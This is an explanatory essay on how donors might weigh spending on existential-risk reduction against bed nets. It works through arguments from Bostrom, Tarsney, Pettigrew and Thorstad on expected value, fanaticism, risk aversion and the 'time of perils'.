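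This makes the claim plausible, though Shulman and Thornley do not estimate how much risk would remain under each policy. Even a small difference in risk can matter greatly to a longtermist. With 10¹⁵ future lives at stake, the last 0.25 percentage points in the example are worth 2.5 trillion lives in expectation, so a longtermist could accept the claim and still want the government to spend almost any amount on the rest.

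Shulman and Thornley answer such a longtermist mainly on political grounds. Voters would not keep a strong longtermist government in office, since it might pay scientists to abandon slightly risky research, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to cover the cost. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit themselves to cost-benefit analysis in politics, and not to treat it as a first step towards something more demanding.

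Longtermists still have to win support for what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge would save too few people alive today to pass a cost-benefit test on that basis alone. But cost-benefit analysis can also count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, and longtermists can try to persuade them to support refuges. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

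The two approaches also lead funders to divide money differently between catastrophes. Ord gives full-scale nuclear war a 5% probability this century but puts the existential risk from it at 0.1%, because humanity would probably recover. The nuclear danger is about half as large as the danger from AI if funders count present lives, but a hundredth as large if they count only permanent losses.

Counting only people alive today may also change which AI policies a donor favors. People alive today will die of old age or disease unless medicine improves enormously, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might bring that improvement. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that for existing people, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. *The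 Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which discounts the future but still counts it, reaches a much stricter limit. In its main scenario, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, and society should accept an immediate one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. A donor who counts only the living therefore can't assume that work to slow AI down helps them, because if Bostrom is right, some of that work could shorten their lives.

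### Whether a 1% risk is enough

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who doesn't consider himself a longtermist, thinks people can make the case for reducing extinction risks without the philosophy of future generations. He wrote *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (2022) for effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He argues that most of what they do about these risks is justified if they believe that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI is 10% to 20%. He points out that we demand far better than a 0.1% failure rate from bridges and aeroplanes.

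Nanda was writing about how to introduce newcomers to the subject, mostly with careers in mind, and the argument works well for that purpose. A 1% chance that 8 billion people die is 80 million expected deaths, and a danger of that size deserves attention on almost any moral view. But before funding work on it, a donor also needs to know how much of the risk the money would remove. Eli Lifland makes this objection to Nanda in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* and tries to supply the missing numbers.

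At $5,000 a life, $1 billion spent on nets saves 200,000 people (if nets can absorb that much at the same price). To match them when the risk is 1%, $1 billion of prevention has to remove 0.25% of that risk. Published assumptions about what the money achieves fall well above and well below this:

| Assumption | Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Baseline risk needed to match nets |
|---|---|---|
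| Greaves and MacAskill, AI safety | 1% | 0.25% |
| Lifland, AI safety | 0.33% | 0.75% |
| Lewis, all extinction risks | 0.01% | 25% |
| Greaves and MacAskill, health systems against pandemics | 0.004% | 62.5% |

A 1% risk is enough under either assumption about AI safety, but far too low under the other two. The shares are based on judgement, and different judgements can change them greatly. For pandemics, Lifland uses the health-systems figure and Ord's 3% risk to get about $104,000 per life saved. He then adopts $1,000 instead, because the original researchers called their estimate conservative. That hundredfold adjustment changes pandemic prevention from a much worse choice than nets to a better one.

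Other estimates vary just as widely. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, suggests that $100 billion could lower the risk by a percentage point, which works out to $1,000 per life if 10 billion people are at stake. If the total risk is 3%, a figure the article also uses, the money would have to remove a third of it. 80,000 Hours calls its estimate an informed guess but wouldn't be surprised if the next billion dollars saved lives for under $100 each. It also converts Lewis's mean of $9,200 per year of life to about $300,000 per life. The cost of saving a life with nets lies between these extremes, so a donor who counts only present lives can't tell from the published range which option is better.

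Economists who find that society should spend heavily on AI risk are also answering a somewhat different question, which is how much it would be worth paying to eliminate the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk from Covid-19 of roughly 0.3%. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts society's willingness to pay even higher, at 10% or more of consumption each year to avoid a risk of about 1%. These estimates do not show that any available project would eliminate the risk, and Jones makes his 5% conditional on how effective the spending would be.

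### Why a donor faces a stricter test

A government doing cost-benefit analysis asks whether a project is worth more than it costs. Many projects can pass, and it can raise taxes or borrow to fund them. A donor has a fixed sum, so preventing catastrophes has to do more good per dollar than the best alternative, which may be in a much poorer country. Lifland likewise responds to Shulman and Thornley that donors should compare catastrophe prevention with the best opportunities anywhere, not with what the US government will pay to save an American.

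A government that values a life at $7 million will approve projects that cost up to 1,400 times as much per life saved as bed nets. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves. If deaths in other countries are counted too, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives, at $80,000 each. That is far less than a rich country's government would pay, but 16 times the cost of saving a life with nets. To match nets, the package would have to lower the risk by 1.6 percentage points, which is most of the 1.85% risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade.

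A donor could instead fund only the package's work on AI safety and governance, which has a budget of at most $10 billion. That work would be as cost-effective as nets if it lowered the risk by 0.04 percentage points, or about 4% of the risk from AI over the decade on Ord's figures. A donor who thinks it could achieve that much has a reason to fund it that doesn't depend on the far future or the government's price for a life.

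How much a donation achieves also depends on what others spend. Ben, a commenter on Lifland's post, guesses that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk is very cost-effective, but that donations made after tens of billions more would achieve 10 to 100 times less. If returns to AI safety fell that much, the 0.75% break-even risk in Lifland's row of the table would rise to between 7.5% and 75%. Ben thinks a donor who counts only people alive today could easily prefer nets, and agrees with Shulman that the US government should spend more. Founders Pledge advises members who value future generations to make existential risk a top priority.

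Donors could also pay for advocacy. Shulman and Thornley hope that people willing to make sacrifices for others will press governments to adopt measures like theirs. Spending $10 million on nets would save 2,000 people, and the package would save 5 million in expectation, so a $10 million campaign would match nets if it raised the chance that the government funds the package by 1 in 2,500. This calculation counts only the donor's money as a cost and assumes that the package reduces risk by 0.1 points. If the true reduction were 0.05 points, the campaign would have to raise the chance by 1 in 1,250. The package would also fail the government's own test on the $7 million valuation, so the donor would be lobbying for a bad use of public money.

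## Enormous futures and tiny probabilities

Donors who count future people have to decide how many to expect, and some published estimates are far larger than Shivani's 10¹⁵. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom imagines a civilisation that uses the energy of the reachable universe to run human minds on computers. He calculates that it could support 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of about a century each. Even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, he concludes, lowering existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

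### Bostrom's arithmetic

A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives is an expected 10⁵⁰. One billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰. The reduction in risk therefore saves

10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

in expectation. A hundred billion times a billion is only 10²⁰, so Bostrom's stated benefit is ten billion times too small. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum found the same discrepancy in a discussion called *help me understand this expected value calculation*. One reader wondered in the thread whether Bostrom meant the old British billion, which is a million million. That doesn't rescue the figure, because the product would then be 10²⁴ lives and the stated benefit 10²⁶, a hundred times too large. It looks like a simple slip. A more cautious calculation in the same paper, which Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes at the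 start of a series on inflated estimates, multiplies correctly: 10¹⁶ lives and a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point give 100 million lives.

The slip doesn't change the conclusion. Suppose the tiny reduction in risk costs $10 million, which would save 2,000 people if spent on nets. The reduction is better than nets by a factor of 5 × 10²⁶ using the correct product, and by 5 × 10¹⁶ using the one Bostrom printed. The exact value of the 1% isn't important either. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, points out that Bostrom's totals describe how many people could exist, not how many we should expect, so Bostrom needs the 1% to convert a possible total into an expected one. If he had used one in a billion instead, reducing the risk would still be far better than buying nets.

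A wide margin is usually good news, as it was for Shivani, but Bostrom's is so wide that almost any project passes. With 10⁵⁰ expected lives at stake, a $10 million grant matches nets if it lowers the risk by 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷, and nobody could have evidence that a grant's effect was positive but smaller than that. A vaccine laboratory would pass, and so would a hand-washing poster campaign if it were very slightly more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it. In an Oxford talk, *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2019) takes this to be the point of Bostrom's passage: the future is so large that no relevant probability is small enough to offset it. If that is right, the donor's probability estimate doesn't guide the decision, and there is no reason to pay for a better one.

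The donor still has to judge, as Shivani did, whether the project does more good than harm and how it compares with other ways of lowering the same risk, and Bostrom's calculation doesn't help with either.

### Fanaticism and the mugger

Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any certain moderate good. The usual illustration is a thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*. In a simple version from WIT, the worldview investigations team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, a stranger asks for your wallet, which contains $1, and promises to pay you $1 billion tomorrow. If you think there is more than a 1 in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, you maximise expected value by handing it over.

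You could reply that larger promises are less believable. If your credence in a promise falls at least as fast as the promised sum rises, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. This reply works against muggers, but not when the odds are known, as in the St Petersburg game. Somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and you win $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ...), which is therefore infinite. Someone who maximises expected money should pay any finite price to play, although three games in four pay $4 or less.

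An argument from the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson makes fanaticism hard to avoid, even if we reject maximising expected value. In WIT's version, we start by saving one life for certain. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 is surely better. Saving 10 billion times as many again, with a probability of 0.999998, is better still. If we keep multiplying the lives by 10 billion and squaring the probability, after another 24 steps the probability is about 3 in a million billion. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than saving one life for certain.

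To stop the chain, a donor has to say that at some step no increase in the number of lives could make up for the lower probability. The chain also works with smaller drops, for example 1% of the remaining probability at a time, which makes any stopping point harder to defend. Alternatively, the donor can deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next. They could then prefer each gamble to the one before and still prefer the original sure thing to the last gamble, which would make it difficult to choose.

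### Ignoring small chances

The most direct way to stop tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs from dominating a decision is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. WIT calls this rule rounding down and includes it among the decision theories in its Portfolio Builder Tool. A player who ignores chances below 1 in 10³⁰ values the St Petersburg game at $99.

The rule has some appeal when a gamble is offered only once. WIT compares a certain gain of 990 with a gamble that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a million and otherwise loses 10. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value, 990.01. Over millions of rounds the wins would cover the losses, but someone who plays once will almost certainly lose.

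Ignoring tiny probabilities causes a problem when many people each contribute a little. The philosopher Richard Chappell, whose example WIT discusses, imagines an asteroid on course to kill everyone. A billion people could each build a missile with an independent 1 in a billion chance of deflecting it. Together they would have about a 63% chance of success, but if they all ignore chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody builds one. Shivani has the same problem. Her $10,000 lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, so under this threshold her gift is worthless. A foundation that gave the full $1 billion would lower it by 1 in 100,000, which is above the threshold. It is hard to see why splitting the same work among 100,000 donors should stop it being worth funding.

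The rule also gives a donor no way to choose between options whose chances of success fall below the threshold. If offered a choice of two free missiles, one with a 1 in a billion chance of working and the other with a 1 in 2 billion chance, they should obviously take the first, but the rule rounds both chances down to zero. If they keep the original probabilities for such cases, they need a reason for ignoring them elsewhere. The simplest form of the rule, which ignores each unlikely outcome, also depends on how finely the donor describes the outcomes, because enough detail makes every outcome unlikely. A more careful form ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at the two ends.

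WIT thinks that rounding down is much easier to defend for vague credences than for known chances. A roulette player knows the odds at a well-run casino, but at an unfamiliar one must also guess whether the wheel is fair. Our credence in the mugger's honesty is a similar guess, and we don't have the evidence to say whether it should be one in a billion or one in a trillion. WIT argues that we are sometimes entitled to ignore such numbers when our evidence is too coarse to distinguish them. This gives the threshold a basis, because it is the point below which we can't tell one probability from another.

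That seems a fair verdict on Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰, because nobody can tell a benefit that small from an equally small harm. It fits Shivani less well. If there is decent evidence that $1 billion of safety work lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, splitting the cost among 100,000 people shrinks each person's share of the effect but doesn't weaken the evidence. She should therefore ask how good the evidence is for the whole programme.

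### Putting a ceiling on value

A donor can also cap the value of any outcome. If no future counts for more than 10¹⁴ lives, Bostrom's reduction saves at most a millionth of a life, and nets do more good. The donor's estimates then matter again, because a $10 million project has to lower the risk by more than 2 in 100 billion to beat nets, and people can at least argue about whether it does.

This donor would be indifferent to everything above the ceiling. If a civilisation of 10²⁰ people lost 99% of them, the donor would have to regard the loss as nothing, because the remaining 10¹⁸ would still be above the ceiling. They would also refuse to exchange a certain 10¹⁴ happy lives for a 99.9% chance of a million times as many. If value instead approached the limit gradually, with each extra life counting for a little less, very large losses would still count for almost nothing. The value of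 saving a child would also depend on how many other people exist, including any on planets nobody will ever visit. Choosing a ceiling is also no less arbitrary than choosing a threshold for probabilities.

### When the effects of a grant fade

Bostrom's calculation assumes that preventing a catastrophe now secures everything that could follow. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) drops that assumption and asks whether a donor who maximises expected value should still fund the long-term project.

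Tarsney compares two grants of $1 million. One pays for public health programmes and produces 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equivalent to a year of life in good health. The other pays for work on existential risk, such as research on new pathogens, and slightly raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists 1,000 years from now. If the second grant succeeds, its benefits continue until some later event makes the success irrelevant. For example, humanity might destroy itself in the year 5000 anyway, or another intelligent species might have evolved to replace humanity if it had died out. Tarsney calls such events *exogenous nullifying events* and assumes that they occur at a constant average rate of r per year. The probability that none has occurred after t years is then e⁻ʳᵗ.

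If humanity never leaves Earth, the expected benefit is roughly

p × v ÷ r

where p is the increase in the probability of surviving the 1,000 years, v is the value of each year of civilisation, and 1 ÷ r is the average wait for a nullifying event. (This holds while the wait is much shorter than the 500 million years for which Tarsney assumes the Earth stays habitable.) He sets v at 6 billion QALYs. For p he supposes that humanity could improve its chance of survival by one percentage point if it did nothing else for 1,000 years. A grant of $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Each year of civilisation then adds 0.00012 QALYs to the expected benefit, and the grant needs 83 million years to match the health programmes.

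Settling other stars shortens the wait. Tarsney assumes that settlement starts in 1,000 years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and that each star supports 300 million people. The expected benefit becomes

p × ∫ (v + w × n(t)) e⁻ʳᵗ dt

where w is the value of each settled star per year and n(t) is the number of stars settled by year t. The integral runs until the last stars burn out. Because n(t) grows with the cube of time, making nullifying events ten times rarer can raise the expected benefit ten thousandfold. The table gives the value of the long-term grant as a multiple of the value of the health grant.

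| Nullifying events per year | Humanity settles other stars | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 4.4 trillion | 1.2 |

With settlement, the health grant is the better choice if the rate exceeds about 1 event in 7,400 years. The deciding probability is therefore the danger to civilisation after the year 3000, which no survey about this century measures. Tarsney thinks the rate is below 1 in 100 a year and could be almost anything less. The most pessimistic published estimate he knows of, Martin Rees's 50% chance that humanity does not survive the century, implies about 1 in 145 a year. If that rate lasted for ever, the health grant would win by a very wide margin.

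A donor who maximises expected value can't rely only on the most plausible rate, though, because the long-term grant would be worth so much if the rate were very low. Suppose the donor puts the chance of settlement at one in 1,000 and, if settlement happens, the chance of a rate of 1 in a million or lower also at one in 1,000. Together these make a one in a million chance, and multiplying 47 million by that leaves the long-term grant worth at least 47 times the health grant. If the donor also allows a one in a million chance that computers around each star will run enormous numbers of simulated minds, the multiple rises to about 160 billion. Tarsney concludes that the longtermist case is robust for anyone who accepts expected value without reservation.

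But the factor of 47 depends almost entirely on cases in which the grant prevents extinction, humanity settles the stars and civilisation proves extremely stable. The probability of all three is 2 × 10⁻²⁰, or 1 in 50 billion billion. Tarsney measures this dependence by asking how much probability a donor would have to trim from the best and worst outcomes of each option before the choice changed. He thinks the answer could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and many people would call it fanatical to let such small probabilities decide the choice. Someone more optimistic about the grant and about space settlement might have to trim 10⁻⁸ or more.

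Most of that disagreement could come from p. Tarsney regards his own value as almost certainly far too low. 80,000 Hours guesses that $100 billion could lower extinction risk by a percentage point, which implies a p of 1 in 10 million, 5 million times higher than Tarsney's. With that figure, each year of civilisation on Earth adds 600 QALYs, and the long-term grant overtakes the health grant if civilisation lasts another 17 years on average after the first 1,000. The donor does not have to assume that people will settle other galaxies or create simulated minds. Whether a grant relies on fanatical reasoning therefore depends heavily on how much difference it makes, and a funder who knows the project may have some evidence about that.

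Fading effects also matter when choosing between long-term projects. Later generations can undo a political reform, or carry it out themselves if nobody does it now, so its effects probably fade faster than those of preventing extinction. This weakens the case for Shivani's option of improving a world government, because nearly all of its value came from a 1 in 1,000 chance that the improvement would last.

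Tarsney has also proposed a decision rule under which donors have to reject an option only if another *stochastically dominates* it, meaning that the other option is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. A long shot can't dominate a sure benefit when we consider the two alone. But a donor is also unsure how much value the rest of the universe contains, and if that uncertainty is wide enough, the long shot can dominate. With p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, this would require the middle half of the donor's estimates of that value to span more than 50 trillion times the value of the health grant. Tarsney doubts that this much uncertainty is clearly warranted, so the donor may be free to choose either grant.

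### A donor who fears the worst future

Two donors who agree on every probability and every value can still reach opposite decisions. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives a donor three options. The donor can keep the money, which preserves the status quo; give it to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction this century by 1 in 100,000; or give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity and raises that probability by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion.

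One unit of value is a year of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure. The last two columns of the table show what each future contributes to the value of the status quo, first in expected value and then for a moderately risk-averse donor.

| Future | Probability | Value | Expected value | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ | 100 trillion | 0.32 trillion |
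| Long and mediocre, or short and happy | about 99% | 10¹¹ | 0.1 trillion | 0.1 trillion |
| Extinction this century | 1% | 10⁴ | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| A billion miserable years | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ | −1 trillion | −1.5 trillion |

The happy future outweighs the miserable one by 100 to 1 in expected value, so survival is well worth having. The Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units, compared with about 7,000 from saving 100 young children.

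*Risk aversion* means giving bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak and explains it with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who can see 49 new species for certain at one reserve or take a 50% chance of seeing 100 at another. The gamble has the higher expected value, but it doesn't seem irrational to take the 49. In Buchak's theory the weight of an outcome is

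R(chance of doing at least this well) − R(chance of doing better)

where R is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If R(x) = x, the weights are ordinary probabilities. If R(x) = x¹·⁵, a 50% chance of the best outcome gets a weight of only 0.35, so a birdwatcher with this attitude would accept 35 certain species in place of the gamble.

The same function cuts the weight of the happy future to about 1/300 of its probability and raises the weight of the miserable one by half. This makes the whole prospect worth less than extinction, so the donor should prefer the Quiet End Foundation to the status quo, and the status quo to the Happy Future Fund.

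Pettigrew reports this ranking for exponents of 1.5 and above. It reverses at about 1.41 on his figures. A donor who would accept 35 birds for certain should fund the end of humanity, while one who would require 40 should fund its survival.

Pettigrew tried every probability of extinction from 0 to 1, and a donor with an exponent of 1.5 always preferred the Quiet End Foundation. The ranking is therefore the same at Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 and at the 1 in 50 that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave in August 2022. The ranking does depend on the probability of the miserable future. If that probability were below about 1 in 24 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the same donor should switch to the Happy Future Fund, and nobody could gather evidence precise enough to tell those two figures apart.

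This kind of risk aversion therefore does not prevent fanaticism. The donor's choice now depends entirely on a 1 in 10 million chance of a terrible future, rather than on a 1 in 100,000 chance of a wonderful one, as it did under expected value. The risk-averse donor should even prefer the Quiet End Foundation to saving the 100 children, by about 9 million units to 7,000. A donor who dislikes long shots because the money will probably achieve nothing has a different concern, which is a reason to fund nets.

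A donor might wonder why their personal attitude to risk should count in a moral decision. Pettigrew answers with the example of eight climbers roped together on a dangerous slope. Five would accept the risk of going on and three would not, and he thinks the leader should turn back. He argues that when a decision could harm other people, the more cautious among them deserve extra weight. Since most people are risk-averse, he concludes, even a donor who isn't should choose as if they were. This is plausible for climbers who can all go home safely, but less convincing when the supposedly cautious option is to end humanity, because most cautious people would hardly consider that cautious.

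Pettigrew doesn't insist on the conclusion either. He expects many readers to treat it as a refutation of the longtermist's values or of judging acts only by their consequences, and he doesn't say which lesson to draw. The ranking is also sensitive to the assumed values. The donor with an exponent of 1.5 should fund survival if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable as its pleasures alone. For a donor with an exponent of 1.6, the factor would have to be about 8.

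Such a donor may refuse on principle to fund extinction, but they still need to decide what to fund, because the Happy Future Fund ranks below doing nothing. A better option is work that makes the surviving futures less likely to be miserable, such as preventing a permanent dictatorship. Pettigrew finds that if both organisations also spend some of their money on improving the future in case humanity survives, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 soon comes to prefer the Happy Future Fund. A donor with an exponent of 2 needs a much larger shift towards such work. On his original figures, a project that removed 1/100,000 of the chance of the miserable future, and made a mediocre one more likely instead, would be worth about 15 million units to the donor with an exponent of 1.5, more than the Quiet End Foundation offers.

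## When a higher risk makes prevention worth less

In the formula p × f × L, doubling the probability of extinction doubles the expected number of lives saved. This assumes that L, the number of lives at stake, does not depend on p. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that a world in great danger now may stay in great danger, in which case it would probably have a short future, with far fewer lives to protect. He makes the argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), which extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and in a later version, *High risk, low reward*. If he is right, people who publish alarming estimates to win support for prevention may be weakening the case for it.

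### The same danger every century

Suppose every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and every century brings the same probability of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity reaches the end of it. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

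At a risk of 20% per century this comes to 4v, or four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it is 999v.

Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and does nothing about later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets this century's v and the expected value of everything afterwards, which add up to v ÷ r. The project is therefore worth

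f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

and r has dropped out. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth 0.1v whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, the project adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival brings an expected five centuries. At 2%, it adds a tenth as much to the chance of survival, but survival brings ten times as many centuries.

Perhaps it's fairer to compare equal cuts in percentage points, since halving a risk of 20% may be harder than halving one of 2%. This comparison weakens the case for prevention for a pessimist, Thorstad's term for someone who puts the risk at around 20% a century. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.01v ÷ r, which is 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

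The funder with $10 million can still calculate a break-even probability, but the project may now be the better choice when the risk is below it rather than above it. Suppose that v is 10 billion lives and that the project lowers this century's risk by 1 in 50 million. It saves 200 ÷ r lives in expectation, which is 1,000 if the risk is 20% and 10,000 if it is 2%. Nets save 2,000, so the break-even probability is 10%, and the funder should choose the project if the risk is lower than that.

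Prevention can still be a good use of money in this model. If $10 million removes 1/100,000 of the risk, whatever the size of the risk, the project saves 100,000 lives, 50 times as many as nets would save for the same money. But the model rules out enormous ratios like Bostrom's, because even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only v.

The effect also comes entirely from later centuries. The present century's share of the total f × v is f × r × v, which still rises with the risk. A donor who counts only people alive today can therefore ignore this argument, and Thorstad says it does little to challenge projects justified by their benefits to those people alone.

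### A future that gets better

Future centuries may be worth more than this one because more people may be alive and their lives may be better. Thorstad tries several growth rates for this value. In the table, v is the value of the present century, and each entry is the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk 20% a century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
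|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| The Nth century is worth N times v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| The Nth century is worth N² times v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| The Nth century is worth N³ times v | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth makes prevention more valuable at every level of risk, but it adds much more value at the optimist's, because the best centuries come late and a civilisation facing less risk is more likely to reach them. The last row roughly corresponds to humanity spreading through space in all directions at a steady speed. Thorstad thinks this expansion is unlikely to start soon, and a delay would make the figures much smaller, especially the pessimist's.

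A project might also lower the risk in later centuries. An institution that abolished all existential risk for the next 300 years would be worth 3v. If the risk starts at 20%, cutting it by a tenth in this century and every later one is worth only five-ninths of v, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. That is a lot of lives, but a strange result for a project that would have to keep working for as long as humanity exists.

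### The time of perils

The argument so far assumes that r is constant, but most people who think we are in great danger don't believe that. They tend to think that existential risk is high now, because humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and that the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis, a name he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

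Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each century after that. Survival now brings about 10,000 centuries in expectation instead of five. Removing a tenth of this century's risk adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, so it is worth about 200v, compared with 0.1v under constant risk. If this century's risk were 2%, removing a tenth of it would be worth only 20v. A higher present risk makes prevention more valuable again, as in the original formula, because L no longer depends on p. (A cut of a full percentage point is worth about 100v at either level.)

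The danger may not end in 2100, though. If it lasts for N centuries, the project is worth approximately

f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × value of the safe future

plus at most f × v for the dangerous centuries themselves. The factor (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of getting through the other dangerous centuries, which the project does nothing about. With a 20% risk in each of them, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth:

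| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

*High risk, low reward* compares this with a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die however much they spend on surviving Saturday, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

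Under the formula, a higher risk strengthens the case for prevention only up to a point. For a project that removes a fixed fraction of this century's risk, the value of reaching the safe future peaks when r is 1 ÷ N, where N is the number of centuries the danger lasts. If the danger lasts two centuries, the peak is at 50%, so nearly any increase in the estimate favours prevention. If it lasts ten centuries, the peak is at 10%. In that case, with a later risk of 0.01% a century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 39v if the risk is 10% a century and 27v if it is 20%. A funder therefore needs some view of how long the danger will last to tell whether a higher estimate should move money towards prevention.

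### Three mistakes in published estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that well-known calculations leave out this kind of consideration. One is Bostrom's cautious example, in which lowering the risk by 1 in 100 million saves an expected 100 million of 10¹⁶ future lives. Those lives are spread over a billion years, or ten million centuries, so the calculation uses the *cumulative* risk over that whole period. Thorstad thinks we should ask about the risk in each century, since that is what people today can affect. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk per century has to be below about 2 in a million, which is roughly 100,000 times lower than the pessimist's estimate for this century.

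Calling this a mistake in arithmetic seems a little harsh, because Bostrom's product is right if surviving the present danger more or less guarantees the rest of the future. He has in effect assumed a time of perils without defending it. The same goes for Shivani's 10¹⁵ future people, a figure Greaves and MacAskill derive from a 1% chance that civilisation lasts a billion years. A constant risk would have to be below about 1 in 2 million per century to give a chance that high. The figure makes sense as a 1% credence that the future will be extraordinarily safe, with the other 99% adding almost nothing to the expected number of people.

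Thorstad's second objection concerns *background risk*, the danger from everything a project doesn't address. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose pandemic estimates Greaves and MacAskill used, assumed that 10 billion people would live on Earth for the next million years unless a pandemic killed them. With one of their three methods, they estimated the chance of such a pandemic this century at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 7,100. If spending $250 billion removes 1% of that risk, each year of life saved costs between $18 and $50. But people saved from the pandemic could still die in a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. Thorstad calculates that if the spending affects risk only this century, a year of life costs $35,000 to $100,000 when the total risk is 20% a century, and $1,800 to $5,000 when it is 1%. He assumes that good global health programmes can save a year of life for about $100.

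On his formula, the pandemic spending matches that $100 only if the total risk is below about 1 in 1,800 per century, or below 1 in 5,000 with the lower pandemic estimate. The case for pandemic prevention therefore requires AI to pose very little risk. This conclusion assumes that the danger from AI continues century after century. If that danger ends by 2100, a person saved from a pandemic has to survive it only once, and a 20% total risk reduces the value of the years after 2100 by only about a fifth.

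The remaining complaint concerns *population dynamics*. Estimates of future lives often start from how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, and assume that the population reaches that number. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then decline, because women in rich societies have fewer than two children on average. Thorstad reports a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. Then only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if no catastrophe kills everyone.

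If 30 billion people are still to come, 38 billion lives are at stake, counting the living. A $10 million project that removes 1/100,000 of the risk then matches bed nets at a baseline risk of about 0.5%. That is a fifth of the 2.5% threshold when counting only people alive today, and close enough to published estimates of extinction risk that the exact figure again affects the funder's decision. But projecting birth rates for thousands of years is very speculative, and Thorstad invites readers to be sceptical about it. He argues only that doubting the projected population decline doesn't justify assuming that humanity will fill the galaxy.

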